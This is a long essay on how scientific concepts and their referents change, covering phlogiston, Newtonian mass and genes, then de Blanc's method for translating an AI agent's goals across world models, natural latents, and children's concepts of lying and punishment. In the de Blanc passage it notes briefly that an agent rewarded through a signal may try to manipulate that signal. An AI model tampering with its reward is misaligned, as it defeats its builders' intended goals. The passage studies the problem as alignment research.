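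Kitcher answers that the name refers to the kind that best fits what the speaker would be willing to apply it to. A speaker who would refuse to call a wolf or a horse a tiger has not used "tiger" to name the carnivores or the mammals. This seems right, but it brings back some of what the causal theory was meant to avoid, since what a person would refuse to call a tiger depends partly on their ideas about tigers. Sankey concedes this openly in *Translation Failure Between Theories*. He thinks that a speaker who names a kind by pointing must also have a category in mind, such as "species", which helps to determine what the word refers to.

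Words for things nobody can observe cause a different problem. Kripke and Putnam suggested that scientists can name such things by their effects, so that a term refers to whatever causes a certain phenomenon. But then, as Sankey points out, a term could fail to refer only if the phenomenon were not real or had no cause. If "phlogiston" referred to whatever is responsible for burning, it would refer to oxygen, and Joseph Priestley would have been right that phlogiston exists.

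Sankey concludes that scientists who introduce a term like "phlogiston" must also describe how the thing produces its effects. It isn't enough to describe phlogiston as whatever burning things give off, because a burning candle gives off carbon dioxide and water vapour. Antoine Lavoisier, who developed the oxygen theory, also thought that burning releases something, which he called caloric, the "matter of heat". He held that caloric separates from oxygen gas when the oxygen combines with the fuel. Phlogiston, by contrast, was supposed to be in the fuel beforehand, and burning was supposed to be its escape. Nothing plays that role in Lavoisier's chemistry, so in Sankey's view "phlogiston" refers to nothing.

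Bishop and Stich's *The Flight to Reference* (1998) gives a reason to be careful with arguments of this kind. One of its examples is a dispute about whether beliefs exist. If the everyday theory of the mind is badly wrong, a philosopher who favours the description theory will say that "belief" refers to nothing, so there are no beliefs. One who favours the causal theory will say that there are beliefs and that people were mistaken about them. Neither has shown that his theory of reference is right, and until he does, he can't use it to draw conclusions about what exists. Similarly, Sankey's result that "phlogiston" refers to nothing supports his account only because we already know that phlogiston does not exist. Chemists established that in part by weighing metals before and after heating them in air.

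### Priestley's new air

"Dephlogisticated air" describes something that doesn't exist, air from which phlogiston has been removed, but Priestley used the term for a real gas that he had collected in bottles. He obtained it by heating the red calx of mercury (mercury oxide) with a burning lens. According to his theory, a calx turns back into metal by taking in phlogiston, so he reasoned that the gas must be air that had lost its phlogiston. In 1774, before he reached this view, he had taken it for nitrous oxide, a gas he already knew.

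Kitcher responds to such cases by arguing that different uses of one term can have different referents. When Priestley described breathing dephlogisticated air, he was referring to the gas he had breathed, which was oxygen. The term referred to nothing when he used it to mean air with its phlogiston removed, since there is no phlogiston. Historians can therefore credit Priestley with many true claims about oxygen without accepting that phlogiston exists.

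In *Genes*, Kitcher traces each use of a term back to an initiating event, in which someone is either in contact with a thing or intends to refer to whatever fits a description. He thinks scientists want to refer to what their colleagues refer to, to natural kinds, and to things they can specify, and that these aims sometimes conflict. To determine what a scientist was referring to on a given occasion, a historian has to work out which intentions best explain why she said what she did. The historian should assume that the scientist's beliefs, desires and surroundings were related in much the same way as ours. Kitcher takes this rule from the philosopher Richard Grandy, who called it the principle of humanity.

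Kitcher defines conceptual change as change in a term's reference potential, which is the set of all the events that its users would accept as initiating their uses of it. Chemists once referred to acids only through samples that someone had labelled as acids. When they learned that acids are compounds that can furnish hydrogen ions, they gained another way to refer to them. By Kitcher's definition, their concept changed even if the word still referred to the same substances.

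Small changes of this sort can eventually replace a concept entirely. Suppose scientists have two ways of referring to something, A and B. They discover a third, C, and later give up A because it turns out to pick out something else. If they then discover D and give up B, neither original way of referring is left, although they never changed everything at once. Kitcher thinks this removes the threat from incommensurability. There may be no modern term with the same reference potential as Priestley's, but a modern chemist can explain what Priestley was referring to on each occasion.

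Sankey objects to choosing a term's translation separately for each use. A French translator can render "bank" as *rive* for the side of a river and *banque* for the business without losing anything, because the English word has two unconnected meanings. But "dephlogisticated air" had only one meaning, and Priestley used it for both the gas in his vessel and the gas in his theory because he thought they were the same. A translator who writes "oxygen" in some places and "air without phlogiston" in others loses that connection. Kuhn had made much the same complaint.

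The philosopher Christina McLeish argues that no principle separates the uses of a word that refer from those that don't. Priestley's thoughts don't supply one, because he believed that the gas fit his description of it. An interpreter who claims that he distinguished the gas from the description is crediting him with modern knowledge, which violates the principle of humanity. His physical contact with the gas doesn't supply a principle either, because contact alone doesn't determine which kind he was naming. McLeish also doubts that there is an answer to what he would have said if he had learned that there was no phlogiston, and she sees no reason why the answer should determine what he was actually referring to. Priestley did hear the case against phlogiston, and he defended the theory until he died in 1804.

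Stathis Psillos similarly objects that Priestley's intention to refer to the stuff he had isolated and his intention to refer to whatever his theory described were too interwoven for either to be dominant. Brigandt (2005) endorses this objection in *An Alternative to Kitcher's Theory of Conceptual Progress*. He adds that Kitcher needs to distinguish descriptions that determine what a term refers to from beliefs people merely hold about the referent, but hasn't explained how.

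I find these objections convincing against the claim that each use had its own definite referent.

These objections are weaker against the more modest claim that what Priestley reported about breathing the gas is true of oxygen, though much of his explanation is not true of anything.

Sankey's alternative is a mixed theory, in which causal contact and description together determine what a term refers to. He thinks that Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" and Lavoisier's "oxygen" referred to the same substance, but that their users classified it differently. Priestley thought it was a modified form of air, which he took to be an element, while Lavoisier thought it was the gaseous form of a separate element. Sankey concludes that the two terms can share a referent without being translations of each other.

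This seems a better description of the case than Kitcher's, but if "phlogiston" refers to nothing because its description is false, we need to know why Priestley's false category doesn't also stop "dephlogisticated air" from referring. The obvious answer is that contact with a sample can make up for a bad description, and nobody had a sample of phlogiston. Sankey doesn't explain how much error such contact can make up for.

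### Renaming many kinds at once

Kuhn almost entirely agreed with the causal theorists about "gold". Gold is easy to recognize, most cultures have a word for it, and the samples that scientists now identify by their atomic number, 79, are mostly the ones that people have always called gold. But he noted that people in antiquity thought of gold as a metal that ripened in the earth, changing slowly from lead through iron and silver. On that view no single form of matter is pure gold, so ancient writers were not always simply mistaken when they used the word for samples that we would reject.

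Kuhn thought that the example of water does not support Putnam's argument. In 1750, chemists classified substances largely by whether they were solid, liquid or gaseous, and they took being liquid to be essential to water. H₂O can also be ice or steam, so the formula covers more than their word did. To pick out what they called water, a modern chemist has to say "liquid H₂O", which names two properties instead of one hidden essence. Kuhn also questioned why two should be enough, since it isn't clear, for example, whether heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, is really water. He concluded that philosophers still have to decide which properties are essential, even with modern science.

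Kuhn also thought that Putnam and Kripke were wrong to treat surface properties as unimportant. Kripke had suggested that gold might turn out to be blue and its yellow colour an optical illusion. Kuhn replied that physicists can largely predict a metal's colour from its atomic structure, so if gold looked blue to normal observers in normal light, its atomic number would not be 79. Similarly, he argued that the liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth, a compound with a very long formula, would be too heavy to evaporate at ordinary temperatures, so it couldn't form clouds and fall as rain. Visitors who saw it do so would report that something was badly wrong with chemistry, not that a word meant something different there.

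Kuhn's main reply is that naming happens again and again, and that scientists sometimes rename a whole set of interrelated kinds at once. In the 1780s, chemists began to classify liquid water with ice and steam. They could hardly do this and still treat solids, liquids and gases as chemically different everywhere else, so they had to reclassify almost everything. Newton's followers likewise had to redraw the boundary between forced and unforced motion all at once. Neighbouring kinds have to change together partly because of the no-overlap principle, which forbids kinds to cut across one another. For Kuhn, kind terms are rigid only between such episodes, and the samples people first pointed to have no special authority afterwards.

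This may not matter much for the town's rule against fouling the water. In a note, Kuhn grants that ordinary people have always used "water" much as they use "gold", and that his argument applies to scientists and philosophers. His argument would matter more for a rule chemists wrote for other chemists, such as one about how to store "airs".

Kuhn's account also partly supports the other side, because he thinks modern scientists can say exactly what chemists in 1750 called water, namely H₂O molecules packed closely together and moving rapidly. If they can, a change of referent doesn't prevent later scientists from knowing what the old word referred to. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* takes a middle position, holding that the referents of such words can change but that Kuhn's side has not conclusively shown that they do.

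*Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2017) offers an explanation of why some words change their referents more easily than others. Suppose a bag of coins that weigh about 5 grams each has a total weight of 51 grams. You will conclude that it holds ten coins, because the number of coins must be whole. Similarly, when a word has only a few possible referents and they are very different from each other, its users can be wrong about a good deal and still refer to the same thing. But if there are many similar candidates, a small change in the theory may be enough to move the word from one to another.

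### One word for two masses

Newton's word "mass" had two possible referents, which were almost equal at the speeds he knew about. Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, distinguishes them. A body's rest mass, m₀, is the same however fast it moves. Its relativistic mass is m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. A body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram moving at 0.6 of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1/0.8 = 1.25 kilograms. At 30 kilometres per second, the speed at which the earth travels around the sun, the body's two masses would differ by only about five millionths of a gram.

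The table shows what happens to some Newtonian claims about mass if we apply them to this body and interpret "mass" in each way.

| Claim | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed. | True: it stays at 1 kg. | False: it rises to 1.25 kg. |
| Momentum is mass times velocity. | False: this gives 180 million kg·m/s, and the real figure is 225 million. | True: 1.25 × 180 million = 225 million. |
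| The masses of colliding bodies add up to the same total afterwards. | False: if two such bodies collide head-on and stick, 2 kg becomes 2.5 kg. | True: the total is 2.5 kg before and after. |
| Force is mass times acceleration. | False: accelerating the body forwards by 1 m/s² takes 1.95 newtons, not 1. | False: it takes 1.95 newtons, not 1.25. |
| If two bodies move at the same speed, the one with more mass has more momentum. | True. | True. |

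No single referent makes all of these claims true. Of the first three, some fit one candidate and some fit the other. Hartry Field discussed this problem in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), he held that the Newtonians' word "mass" did not determinately refer to either quantity but partially referred to both.

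Field also needed a rule for deciding which of their statements were true. On his rule, a sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. The last claim in the table is therefore true, the claim about force is false, and the first three are neither.

Suppose a Newtonian says that mass does not depend on speed and that momentum is mass times velocity. Under this rule the whole statement is false, because each reading of "mass" makes one half false. But neither half is false by itself, because each is true on one reading. Field can therefore say that Newton's theory was false without saying which of the two claims was mistaken. This seems fair to Newton, who had no reason to choose between the two quantities. The drawback is that the rule also gives an odd result for "or". If the Newtonian says that at least one of the two claims is true,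 he is right, although neither of them is true.

The same reasoning applies to the village's speed rule. A driver who races all the way through has broken it on both readings of "fast", and one who crawls has kept it on both. It is neither true nor false that the driver who stopped and then raced broke it. On Field's account, the villagers have to decide what the rule requires of her, because they can't discover what it had always required.

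Other philosophers, and many physicists, reply that "mass" always meant rest mass. In relativity, as in Newton's physics, a body's rest mass is a property of the body itself and doesn't depend on who measures it or how the body is moving. Many physicists now avoid the term "relativistic mass", since that quantity is just the body's energy divided by c². On this view, Newton was right that mass doesn't change with speed, and his formula for momentum was a good approximation for slow bodies. Rest mass doesn't fit Feyerabend's claim that mass was a property of the body for Newton and a relation for Einstein.

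Rest mass is probably the better candidate if we have to choose one. Newtonians thought of mass as the quantity of matter in a body, and it would be odd if a stone acquired more matter just by moving. But it would be equally odd if two stones acquired more matter by colliding, which is what happens to the total of their rest masses. Someone who says that "mass" meant rest mass has to explain why the belief about motion counts for more than the belief about collisions. Physicists' current usage doesn't settle this, because they adopted it after distinguishing the two quantities.

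"Gene" looks like another word of this kind. According to the usual philosophical account, which Kitcher reports, classical geneticists thought the gene was at once the unit that has a function in the organism, the smallest unit that can mutate, and the smallest unit that chromosomes can exchange when they pair up (recombination). Seymour Benzer then showed that the functional unit is typically far larger than the other two. If this account were right, "gene" would have partially referred to all three units.

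Kitcher thinks the history was different. Most classical geneticists did not believe that a mutation changes the whole gene, so they were not using the word for the unit of mutation. Some believed that recombination never happens inside a gene, but this may have been only a belief about genes, not part of what determined the word's referent. In his view, geneticists, including those who rejected the theory that genes are on chromosomes, always referred to segments of chromosomes. But they did not always divide the chromosomes in the same way. If a gene were whatever produces a trait, fruit flies would have a single gene for eye colour, in pieces scattered over several chromosomes. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group instead counted many genes that affect eye colour. Molecular biologists later identified genes by their immediate action rather than their visible effects.

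Partial reference therefore suits "mass" better than "gene". Newtonians had no reason to distinguish the two masses, whereas geneticists were already using "gene" in different ways for different purposes. Brigandt doubts that studying referents is the best way to understand such changes, because two scientists can refer to the same thing without knowing it, and a shared referent doesn't give either of them a reason to change their mind. Brigandt prefers to describe a concept by the inferences and explanations it supports.

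## When can an old concept be translated into a new model of the world?

Brigandt describes a concept by the inferences it supports. This suggests that a machine might carry a concept over to a new model of the world by matching old states to new ones according to what follows from each, without determining what its old terms referred to. In 2011 de Blanc proposed a method of this kind for agents in an ontological crisis, whose goals stop being well defined when they change models.

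One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, because its possible perceptions stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of a universal agent, for example, tries to maximize the numbers that arrive through a reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders want it to change something in the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in that the agent may try to manipulate. He wanted programmers to write a goal for one model they understand, and to have an automatic procedure translate it into every other model the agent might adopt.

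### Matching states by what they lead to

De Blanc's procedure applies to finite state models, which have a fixed list of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a state that depends partly on chance, and the agent gets a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A second matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one.

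A map φ translates new states into old ones by giving the probability φ(o|s) that a new state s corresponds to an old state o. For example, s might be equally likely to correspond to old state 2 or old state 3. The value of s is then the average value of the old states, weighted by these probabilities: U₁(s) = Σ φ(o|s)·U₀(o).

To choose φ, de Blanc also uses a map from old states back to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. With a good pair of maps, each model can be used to approximate the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, use that model to predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back, we should get something close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and for sensor readings.

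De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P·log₂(P/Q). It is zero when Q matches P and grows as Q gives less probability to what P makes likely. If P is certain of an outcome and Q gives it a probability of one half, D is 1 bit. He chooses the two maps that minimize the total:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(His printed formula has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, apparently by mistake, since the matrices would then have the wrong shapes.) This total doesn't include the agent's values, which the procedure carries across after it has found the maps.

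### A corridor with one more cell

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small changes. It got stuck at several different solutions, and the table shows the best map from ten runs. The last column is for a different goal, which is to stand in the third of the four old cells.

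| New cell | Corresponding old cells | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the method gives the answer that almost anyone would give. The map is less accurate in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent moves right from the third of the five cells to the fourth. If we predict this move by way of the old model, the fourth cell gets a probability of only 36%, the right end gets 50%, and there is a 14% chance that the agent hasn't moved. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true at the ends, but the third cell comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

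### Goals the map gets wrong

The last column of the table shows a harder case. In the old corridor, the third cell was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, these are different cells, and the method favors the fourth, which is one step from the right end. If the programmer chose the old cell because a shelf stood two steps from the left end, the agent will stand in the wrong place. De Blanc's agent has only the numbers, so it can't ask what the choice was for, as the villagers could when they had to restate their speed rule.

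The result is completely arbitrary when two old states behave alike and differ only in value. Suppose a museum's robot has one state in which the vase on the shelf is the original and another in which it is a perfect copy. The camera reading and the effect of every action are the same in both states, but the programmer gave the first a value of 1 and the second 0. For any map that links a new state to the original, another map links it to the copy and scores equally well, so which vase the robot will value is left to chance. People often care about such differences.

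The method also gives every new state a value. The probabilities in φ must add up to one, so even a state unlike anything in the old model gets a value between the lowest and highest old values. For example, the method could never simply drop a warning against phlogiston.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also requires the agent to keep the same sensors and actions. He presented it as a starting point for work on the subject, and it shows that a translation can preserve an agent's predictions fairly well without determining what the agent's goal should become.

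### Hidden variables that every explanation needs

A more recent approach starts from the concept and looks for conditions under which it is sure to have a translation. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but explain what they see with different hidden variables, or latents. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob uses a big neural network. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

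They call Alice's variable a natural latent if it meets two conditions, which concern two things that she and Bob can both observe, X₁ and X₂:

- Mediation: once we know the variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. The variable explains all the dependence between them.
- Redundancy: we can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and that each has a variable that satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

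To see why redundancy is enough, suppose that Alice's variable is either "high" or "low", and that Bob's variable doesn't determine which. Since we can learn which it is from X₁, and X₂ must agree, X₁ would still give us information about X₂ after we knew Bob's variable. This contradicts the theorem's assumption that Bob's variable explains all the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could choose X₁ itself as his variable. X₁ trivially satisfies mediation, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂.

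If the old theory's variable is natural, it is guaranteed to be recoverable from any new theory that explains the same observations, even one that draws distinctions the old theory lacked. This suits a change of theory, where we want to translate the old concept into the new theory's terms.

### Two thousand flips of a coin

The theorem still holds approximately when there are small errors in its two conditions. Uncertainty here means conditional entropy, written H(Λ|X), which is the average number of bits of uncertainty about a variable Λ that remain for someone who knows X. Suppose Bob's variable leaves ε₁ bits of the dependence between X₁ and X₂ unexplained, and X₁ and X₂ each leave at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable. Then Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

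Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Carol flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000. If she gets 700 heads in the first batch, she will expect about 700 in the second. If she had already known the bias was 0.7, the first batch would not have changed what she expected from the second, so the bias explains all the dependence between the batches. She can also estimate the bias from either batch, usually to within about 0.03.

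The bias therefore looks like a natural latent, but two estimates of it will rarely agree exactly. Wentworth and Lorell instead apply the theorem to a coarser quantity, the median of a batch, which for a coin is whether most of the flips were heads or tails. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, almost all of it from coins that are nearly fair. By the theorem, any variable that explains all the dependence between the batches leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with one bit for someone who knows nothing.

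The majority is not a natural latent either, because it leaves a lot of the dependence between batches unexplained. If Carol knows only that most flips are heads, a first batch with 950 heads will still raise the number of heads she expects in the second.

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) shows that longer batches don't remove the difficulty with the bias. A second batch of equal length halves the variance of Carol's estimate, which adds ½·log₂2 = ½ bit of information, however many flips she already has. That is small compared with the roughly four bits from the first 1,000 flips, but it means neither batch alone contains all the information about the bias that the two contain together.

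*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) argues that exact natural latents hardly ever exist outside idealized cases, because even slight noise can eliminate them. If Alice and Bob each see the same random bit, that bit is an exact natural latent. If Bob's copy has a 1% chance of being replaced by a random bit, their copies still share 0.955 bits of information, but there is no longer anything informative that both can work out with certainty. Nearly all applications of the theorem therefore have to use its approximate version.

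Another difficulty is that variables like the bias satisfy redundancy only in a looser sense that allows some randomness. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that if a variable nearly meets the looser conditions, some other variable nearly meets the strict ones. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found a fatal flaw in the proof. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, gave a new proof, written with the help of language models and checked by computer. It shows that the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771, which other contributors soon reduced to 96. If the looser errors add up to 0.001 bits, then some variable has strict errors that add up to at most 0.096 bits. For the coin's bias, the looser errors add up to about one bit, so the limit is about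 96 bits, which is too large to be useful.

### When the predictions differ

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether their concepts will survive in future theories. Suppose a follower of Priestley and a follower of Lavoisier take two samples from each of many jars of air. They burn a candle in one sample and put a mouse in the other. Both expect mice to live longest in air from the jars where candles burn longest. The first explains this by how little phlogiston the air contains, and the second by how much oxygen. If either test is enough to grade the air in a jar, both theories must contain something that determines the grade.

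Alice and Bob must agree exactly about the observations that the theorem covers, and they must divide those observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. After a change of theory, scientists may do neither. Alice and Bob can disagree about other observations, however, so the theorem can still apply to part of a science during a revolution. This resembles Kuhn's later view that only some terms become untranslatable.

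*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), an earlier post in the same line of work, shows what can go wrong when predictions differ. In its example, a channel carries a million bits. Alice is almost sure that the output matches the input, while Bob is almost sure that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a thousand trillion. Roughly 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of them of the other's view, as much as correctly predicting fifty tosses of a fair coin would provide. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, and Bob's is empty.

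One commenter replied that this may be how it should be, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can completely change how researchers divide up brain activity. Another doubted that systems trained on slightly different data would differ as Alice and Bob do. Both comments seem fair, because the example is a good model of scientists on either side of a revolution but a poor one of two observers who disagree slightly about everything.

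Two results offer partial repairs. The same post proves a limit on how far apart certain specially constructed latents can be, but this limit weakens as the number of observed variables grows. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* considers a weighted mixture of several models and shows that if a variable stays approximately natural however we change the weights, it is approximately natural for each model separately.

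### From meaning to value

If Alice's goal depends only on a natural latent, she can restate it in Bob's terms. Her variable is a function f of his, so she can value each state of his variable Λᴮ at U(f(Λᴮ)). Wentworth and Lorell expect temperature to be an approximate natural latent over well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium, because any portion reveals the temperature and the portions are nearly independent once it is known. De Blanc's machine for keeping a region at a certain temperature could therefore keep its goal when it adopts quantum physics, if its new model explains why distant parts of the gas have the same temperature.

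Other goals depend on information that no single observation contains. A commenter on *Natural latents the concepts* asked how the theory handles such information. For example, one glass of juice doesn't show whether two children have equal shares. If X₁ and X₂ are the two glasses, "equal shares" fails the redundancy condition, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation. The concept can satisfy the condition if X₁ and X₂ are instead two photographs that each show both glasses. So whether a value's concept is guaranteed to survive can depend on how the observers divide up their evidence.

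Even a perfect translation doesn't settle whether to keep the goal. A physician who learns that dephlogisticated air is oxygen knows exactly which gas he has been recommending, but he may stop recommending it if he also learns that breathing it pure for days damages the lungs.

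## Do children's moral concepts change as their physical concepts do?

Jean Piaget, who studied children's ideas about weight and quantity, also asked them about right and wrong. In one pair of stories, a boy on his way to dinner opens a door and knocks over fifteen cups that he didn't know were behind it, while another boy breaks one cup trying to get some jam when his mother is out. Children of six or seven tended to say the first boy was naughtier, because he broke more cups. Older children chose the second. Piaget found much the same with lies. One boy, frightened by a dog, tells his mother it was as big as a cow. Another falsely tells his mother that his teacher gave him good marks. Younger children thought the first boy had told the worse lie, since no dog is that big, and older ones thought the second had, since he meant to deceive.

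In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget attributed such answers to what he called moral realism, in which young children treat rules as parts of the world that exist whatever anyone thinks or intends. To them, a boy who says something untrue has lied even if he believed it, just as a boy who trips falls whether or not he was careless. Piaget thought that children don't separate physical laws from moral ones until the age of seven or eight, so they believe the sun stays away at night partly because it isn't allowed out. He called this "non-differentiation", and was already describing something like the fused concepts of heat and weight.

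Piaget's stories can't show that young children ignore intentions. The well-meaning boy always did more damage, so a child who considered both intent and damage, but cared somewhat more about damage, would give the same answers as one who considered only damage.

### Lies and mistakes

For most adults, a typical lie is a false statement made with intent to deceive. These two features usually occur together, so a child can use the word "lie" correctly for a long time without showing which one she relies on. Only one is present when a speaker is mistaken, or when someone trying to deceive accidentally tells the truth. For example, Anna might tell her brother that the biscuit tin is empty because she wrongly believes it is, or she might say so to deceive him, not knowing that it really is empty.

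| What Anna thinks | What is in the tin | If falsity makes a lie | If intent makes a lie | If a lie needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tin is empty. | A biscuit | Lie | Not a lie | Not a lie |
| There is a biscuit, and she wants it herself. | A biscuit | Lie | Lie | Lie |
| There is a biscuit, and she wants it herself. | Nothing | Not a lie | Lie | Not a lie |

Philosophers disagree about the last case. Psychologists could compare children's concepts of weight and density with those that all physicists share, but there is no such agreement about lying.

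In *If someone is wrong but sincere, is it a lie?*, Cantarero, Król and colleagues (2025) used comics to show 194 children true and false statements by honest and dishonest speakers. Five- and six-year-olds were more likely to call objectively false statements lies, while nine- and ten-year-olds relied more on the speaker's intention. The experimenters had told the children which speakers were honest, so a lack of information doesn't explain the younger children's answers.

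Younger children also have trouble with the word "mistake". In one of the two studies in *Right and righteous* (Lyon, Quas and Carrick, 2012), 128 children aged three to five correctly connected false statements with "lie", "mistake" and "wrong". But they showed little awareness that a liar has to know the truth and that someone who makes a mistake doesn't.

A four-year-old's "lie" seems closer to a word for falsity alone than to a fusion of falsity and intent by the test that Smith and colleagues used for density. The child mostly ignores intent and doesn't confuse it with falsity. Young children do have some grasp of deception. Airenti and Angeleri (2011) cite evidence that three-year-olds will deceive an adult who asks whether they broke a rule. According to *Epistemology for Beginners* (Mascaro and Morin, 2015), three-year-olds can already judge that a belief is false without confusing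 this with failing to get what one wanted. Children seem to have the ideas that make up the adult concept but not to use them in deciding what counts as a lie.

If so, learning to tell a lie from a mistake is like learning to tell a collie from a poodle. The child divides false statements into two kinds but, like adults, still uses the concept of a false statement.

The English word "wrong" suggests a better candidate for a fused concept. We use it both for an incorrect answer and for a bad act, and a young child may not separate the two. In their other study, with 104 children aged two to five, Lyon and colleagues found that children learned to label statements "truth" and "lie" at about the same time as they came to approve of one and disapprove of the other. In *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, a study of Chinese four- and five-year-olds,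 children were more inclined to treat an untrue statement as the truth if it was meant to benefit both people involved. Their approval apparently affected how they classified it.

This is the kind of mixing that Smith and colleagues looked for, but it has a simpler explanation. Children mostly hear the word "lie" when someone is scolding them, and may take it to mean a bad thing to say. Cantarero and colleagues didn't find the same effect. Their participants judged lies told to help others less harshly than selfish ones, but were no less likely to call them lies. Vendetti (2019) also found that the two judgments were separate. Children's ability to identify lies was associated with understanding that a person can have a false belief, while their moral judgments of lies were associated with understanding what one person thinks about another person's beliefs. So children may mix the description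 with the disapproval, but probably not for long.

### Naughtiness and punishment

Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, looked elsewhere for a fused concept, in the relation between doing wrong and deserving punishment. Susan Carey co-wrote the paper, and its argument resembles the one about weight and density.

The researchers tested 293 children aged four to eight at the Museum of Science in Boston. Each child heard two stories. In one, a boy does harm by accident, as when Jack throws a ball towards the box where it belongs and breaks his mother's mirror. In the other, a boy tries to do harm and fails, as when Cliff throws the ball at the mirror and it lands in the box. The experimenter checked that the child knew what the boy had wanted and what had happened, then asked whether the boy should be punished and whether he was a bad,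 naughty boy. They discarded the answers to any story that a child had misunderstood, which was 28% of the stories told to four-year-olds and 10% overall.

Unlike Piaget's stories, these separate intent from damage. In the first story that each child heard, older children condemned accidents much less often than younger ones did, but about 70% of children condemned failed attempts at every age. (For the second story, the pattern was the other way round. Cushman and colleagues suspect that judging one story affects what a child notices in the next.)

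The children also judged punishment and naughtiness differently. Counting only each child's first answer, 53% said that the boy who caused an accident should be punished, and 34% said that he was naughty. For failed attempts, 56% would have punished the boy and 77% called him naughty. Their judgments of punishment therefore depended more on damage, and less on intent, than their judgments of naughtiness did. Adults do something similar. If two nannies each thoughtlessly leave a baby in a locked car on a hot day and only one baby dies, people tend to judge the two acts equally wrong but want a much heavier punishment for the nanny whose baby died. Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, extends the point to blame, praise and judgments of character, which also differ in how much they depend on what the person was thinking.

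Cushman and colleagues added the two gaps together to measure how far children distinguished between the questions. For the figures above, the sum is 19 + 21 = 40 percentage points. They found no combined gap among four-year-olds, but it was 26 points at age five, 36 at six, 42 at seven and 46 at eight.

They infer that four-year-olds have one concept where older children have two. A young child may not distinguish being naughty from deserving punishment, perhaps because punishment is her main evidence that an act was wrong. Later she acquires a concept of wrongness that depends on what the person meant to do. The researchers' constraint hypothesis is that this concept limits whom she is willing to punish, since someone who did nothing wrong shouldn't be punished. The alternative is that some general ability improves and changes judgments of naughtiness and of punishment at the same pace.

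If the constraint hypothesis is right, older children should be more lenient about punishing accidents only because they are less likely to think the boy naughty. Among children who agree about his naughtiness, age should make no difference to punishment. The results nearly matched this prediction. Judgments of naughtiness accounted for 98% of the relation between age and punishment for accidents, while judgments of punishment accounted for only 27% of the relation between age and judgments of naughtiness.

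The order of the questions also affected whether children wanted to punish the boy who had caused an accident. When the experimenter asked about punishment first, 52% did, compared with only 30% when she asked about naughtiness first. Judgments of naughtiness hardly changed with the order (27% when that question came first and 24% when it came second). Four-year-olds showed no such effect of order.

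The order effect is the stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned the order at random. If children had only been trying to be consistent, their answers about naughtiness would have shifted too. The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because judgments of punishment changed less with age, which left less for naughtiness to account for. Each child took part only once, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any particular child changed her mind about naughtiness before she changed it about punishment.

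### Do the old judgments disappear?

Cushman and colleagues think that the early tendency to condemn whoever causes harm survives into adulthood and competes with the later concept of wrongness, and that this competition explains why people feel torn about the two nannies. One sign of it is what they call blame blocking. When a man shoots at someone and misses, people want to punish him less severely if lightning then happens to kill the victim than if the victim survives. The gunman does the same thing in both cases, but the lightning seems to draw attention to the fact that he didn't cause the death.

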